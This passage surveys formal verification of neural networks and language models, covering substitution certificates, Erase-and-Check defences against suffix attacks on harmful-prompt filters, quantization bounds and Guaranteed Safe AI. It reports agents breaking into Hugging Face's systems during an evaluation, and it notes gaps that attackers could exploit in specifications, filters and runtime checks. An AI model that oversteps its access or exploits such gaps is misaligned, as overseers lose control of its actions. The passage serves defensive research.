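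Another approach lists the permitted substitutions for each word. Suppose a film-review classifier adds up a score for each word and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. In "great but slow", "great" scores 3 and "slow" scores −1. If "great" can be replaced with "fine", which scores 1, and "slow" with "sluggish", which scores −2, the lowest total is −1, so the label can change. The verifier finds this total by adding the lowest score at each position, so it doesn't have to check every combination. Ten replaceable words with six options each would give about 60 million combinations.

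In a real network, the tool computes a range for each number in a word's embedding and propagates these ranges through the layers. Robin Jia and colleagues used this method in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) to train classifiers with certified robustness. On film reviews, their classifiers reached 75% accuracy against adversarially chosen substitutions, compared with 8% for ordinary classifiers. The guarantee is easier to interpret than a radius because it concerns actual texts, but it covers only substitutions on a given list, not changes in word order or whole-sentence paraphrases.

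Randomized smoothing can also work for text if the program hides random words instead of adding noise. Suppose a classifier sees a random 10 words of a 100-word message, and the final label is the one that wins most often. If an attacker replaces five words, the chance that none of them is among the visible ten is

(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 58%.

In those cases the classifier receives the same input as before. The attack can therefore change the vote by at most 42 percentage points. If the original label won 95% of the vote, it still wins at least 53%, and the label is certified against every possible choice of five replacement words. As with images, the certificate is probabilistic. The classifier must also be accurate when given only a tenth of the message.

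*Vertex-Softmax* cites Erase-and-Check as related work. This method protects a filter for harmful prompts against attackers who add meaningless tokens to a prompt so that the filter fails to recognize it. To defend against up to 20 tokens added at the end, the program checks the full prompt and the 20 versions made by removing the last token, the last two tokens, and so on. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. One of the 21 versions is the harmful prompt without the added tokens, so the attack must fail if the filter flags that version.

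This argument applies to a filter of any size because it does not require examining the filter's weights. But the guarantee does not hold if the filter misses the original harmful prompt, and it does not cover attackers who rephrase the request. If the added tokens could be anywhere in a 100-token prompt, the program would have to check more than 10²⁰ versions. Each additional version also gives the filter another chance to reject a harmless prompt by mistake.

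### An attempt on GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. They say they know of no earlier end-to-end verification of a model this size. Much of their work concerns what individual attention heads do. This question comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour.

Earlier research had identified two attention heads in GPT-2's first layer that respond to repeated words. In a sentence that mentions John twice, such a head links the second "John" to the first. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 sentences, allowing every number in the embeddings to change by a small amount. At a limit of 0.0005, they proved that one head kept its main target in all 60 sentences, but they could prove this for the other head in only one sentence. At 0.001, the proof still succeeded for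 the first head in 95% of the sentences, but at 0.002 it failed for both heads.

The limits, 0.001 to 0.002, are far too small to cover a change in wording. Zhang and colleagues calculate that they are 3% to 7% of the change needed to reach the nearest other token. The original sentence is therefore the only real text in the region. The proofs can help researchers compare attention heads, but they do not protect against a user who types something different.

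On BERT-tiny, a much smaller language model, the researchers also tried regions spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence. Both attention heads they examined had easily passed the stable-attention test in the small numerical regions. In the paraphrase regions, one head passed in 43% to 57% of cases and the other in 0% to 57%, depending on the set of paraphrases.

The results for the whole of GPT-2 also depend on an estimate. The method approximates several layers by a single linear function and needs a limit on the error this introduces. A formula gives a guaranteed limit, but in practice the method samples the error and doubles the result. On a four-layer test network, the guaranteed limit was at least 75 times the sampled estimate, which is probably too loose to be useful.

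Zhang and colleagues call all their certified results sound, and their attacks found no counterexample in 450 trials on BERT-tiny and GPT-2. This is good test evidence, but the whole-network results rely on an error estimate from sampling, which can miss the largest error. They are therefore not proofs in the sense used for ReLU networks. The first-layer results do not depend on this estimate. On the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. Attacks suggest that up to 90.9% might be certifiable.

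### Compact proofs

A proof can also concern a model's accuracy on a whole task. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studies transformers with a single attention layer whose task is to output the largest of several numbers. The most obvious proof is to run the model on every possible list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, this takes 64⁴ (about 17 million) runs, and each additional number in the list multiplies the number of runs by 64.

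Understanding how the model works can shorten the proof. Suppose researchers discover that its attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the number with the most weight. A program can then check how much more weight the head gives the larger number in each pair, which takes only 64², or 4,096, comparisons. If the difference is always large enough to overcome the model's other effects, the answer is correct for every list. If the difference is too small for some pairs, the program can still count the lists for which it has proved the answer correct and report a lower limit on accuracy.

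*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which researchers turn an explanation of the model into a verifier program that takes the weights and returns a guaranteed lower bound on performance. A more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound, and a simpler one gives a faster proof. If the explanation is wrong, the bound is poor but the guarantee still holds, so the method also tests whether researchers have understood the model.

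The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. A trained network contains many small effects that no explanation accounts for. If 1,000 such effects each change a score by 0.01 in random directions, they typically add up to about 0.3. A proof has to cover the case where they all point the same way, and the total is then 10. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to replace worst-case guarantees with heuristic estimates of typical behaviour.

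Their models also lacked the feed-forward layers and normalization found in ordinary language models, and the researchers could not greatly shorten the part of the proof about what the attention head copies. In a 2024 follow-up, Wu and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer that combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Their proofs ran three times as fast as testing every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Both tasks are small enough to check exhaustively, so these proofs demonstrate a method but add little assurance about the models themselves.

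More recent work tries to replace parts of a transformer with something easier to analyze. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check whether a circuit extracted from a transformer is equivalent to a short, readable program, meaning that both give the same task answer for every input in a stated domain. To make this possible, the paper replaces softmax with sparsemax, which has no exponentials and which solvers can represent exactly. A proof about such a circuit does not automatically apply to the full model or to a version with softmax.

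*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues for using formal language theory, which lets researchers analyze strings of any length. A weighted automaton has a fixed number of states and assigns a weight to each move between them. Multiplying the weights along a path gives a score for a string, so a small table can describe infinitely many texts. A safety proof about an automaton would cover repeated text generation, not just the next token. Researchers would still have to bound the difference between the automaton and a language model to apply the proof to the model.

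### Quantized language models

Companies often quantize language models to make them cheaper to run, so equivalence would be a useful property to prove. Suppose a proof showed that quantization changes each token's score by at most ε, whatever text comes before it. By the softmax formula, the probability of any next token could then change by a factor of at most e^(2ε). For an answer of T tokens, these factors multiply:

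copy's probability of an answer ≤ e^(2εT) × original's probability of that answer.

The same limit applies to any set of answers of that length, such as those a company considers harmful. If ε is 0.001 and answers have 100 tokens, quantization can multiply the probability of a harmful answer by at most 1.22. If ε is 0.01, the maximum factor is about 7 for 100 tokens and almost 500 million for 1,000 tokens, and the latter is useless as a guarantee.

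Simple worst-case bounds are much larger than 0.01. By the earlier calculation for one-byte quantization, rounding could shift the sum in a neuron with 768 inputs, the width of the small GPT-2 model, by up to 3.0 in a single layer. Difference tracking would give tighter bounds, but attention would loosen those too. *Vertex-Softmax* reports that the guarantees available for large language models cover wrappers, distributions of prompts, tests or records of actions, but not the transformer's worst case. An equivalence proof would have to cover that worst case.

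Statistical tests are more practical. In model equality testing, introduced by Gao, Liang and Guestrin in 2024, a user collects answers to the same prompts from a reference model and from a service that claims to run it, then tests whether the two sets are likely to come from the same distribution. With an average of ten answers per prompt, their test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of change, including quantization. They found that 11 of 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models gave answers with a different distribution from those of the published weights.

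Passing such a test is only limited evidence of equivalence. The test covers only the kinds of prompts the tester chose and, like other random tests, can miss real differences, including rare ones that an attacker could search for. A failed test is hard to interpret, because harmless differences in wording can cause it.

Cryptographic proofs can establish which model produced an answer. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), the zkGPT system can prove in under 25 seconds that a stated GPT-2 model computed a given output, using a proof of about 101 kilobytes. The proof covers quantized arithmetic, but the system does not yet handle long generated answers. A customer could use such a proof to confirm that a provider has not secretly substituted a cheaper model. The proof does not show whether the quantized model behaves like the original, or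 whether either one is safe.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some failures of advanced AI do not involve a small change to an input. For example, OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. To prove that such behaviour cannot occur, engineers would need to specify what an AI system may do to the world.

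*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

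Closed-loop verification of a cruise control network is a small example of the approach that Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend to much more capable systems. The equations of motion are the world model, keeping a safe distance is the specification, and the tool that computes where the cars could be is the verifier. They require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, but it need not be complete. Where possible, it should overestimate what could happen. Engineers who are unsure which world model is right may also use several or assign probabilities to them.

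Dalrymple has since directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme based on these ideas at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent should learn a world model from experience and build a simpler symbolic version of it. A verifier would analyze the symbolic version, and the agent would measure how far that version departs from the learned model.

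The size of that departure limits what a proof can guarantee. Suppose the probabilities in the verified model differ from the true ones by at most 0.001 at every step. After 100 steps, the probability of an accident could be up to 0.1 higher than in the model, so a proof that the model never has an accident would guarantee only a 90% chance of safety. The calculation requires the 0.001 limit to hold in every situation the system can reach, but measurements establish only an average error in the situations researchers have observed.

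### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are unattainable. A proof concerns symbols, and it applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe the world correctly. Dickson thinks no such description is available for the threats that worry people most. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require predicting its effects on human bodies, which biologists cannot do in enough detail. At best, he expects guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

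Evidence about learned world models supports part of this objection. Yu (2026) reviews 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that a model's safety cannot be inferred from its predictive accuracy. An error in what a system observes or remembers can lead to an unsafe decision, and later training can preserve the error. Planning can increase the danger. If a system compares 1,000 plans and its model wrongly rates ten dangerous ones as excellent, the system will probably choose one of the ten, even though the model rates the other 99% correctly.

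Supporters can reply that a guarantee does not need to predict everything. An engineer who cannot model how a disease spreads may still be able to prove that a laboratory machine produces only sequences from an approved list. The proof concerns the machine's software, and experts have to judge only the list. This avoids much of the modelling problem, but the machine also rejects every useful sequence that is not on the list.

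A language model with a trillion parameters could write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification. A small checker would accept the program only if every step of the proof was valid. If the checker is correct, neither a mistake nor deliberate deception by the model could get an invalid proof accepted, so nobody would have to analyze the model's weights. The approach suits programs with precise requirements, such as a compiler or an encryption routine. Medical advice and most conversation have no specification that a checker could use. Even for software, the model could exploit a gap in a badly written specification.

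For agents that use tools, engineers can place the checks around the model. *Vertex-Softmax* mentions AgentSpec, RvLLM and ProbGuard, which enforce explicit rules on an agent's actions or on records of what it does. A rule could block every connection to a computer outside an approved list, regardless of how the agent decided to connect. To guarantee this, engineers would have to show that every connection passes through the check and that the agent cannot alter the checking software. These are questions about operating systems and networks, where engineers already use formal proofs. The rule would still permit any harmful action that uses only approved connections, such as sending a convincing but false message to an approved address.
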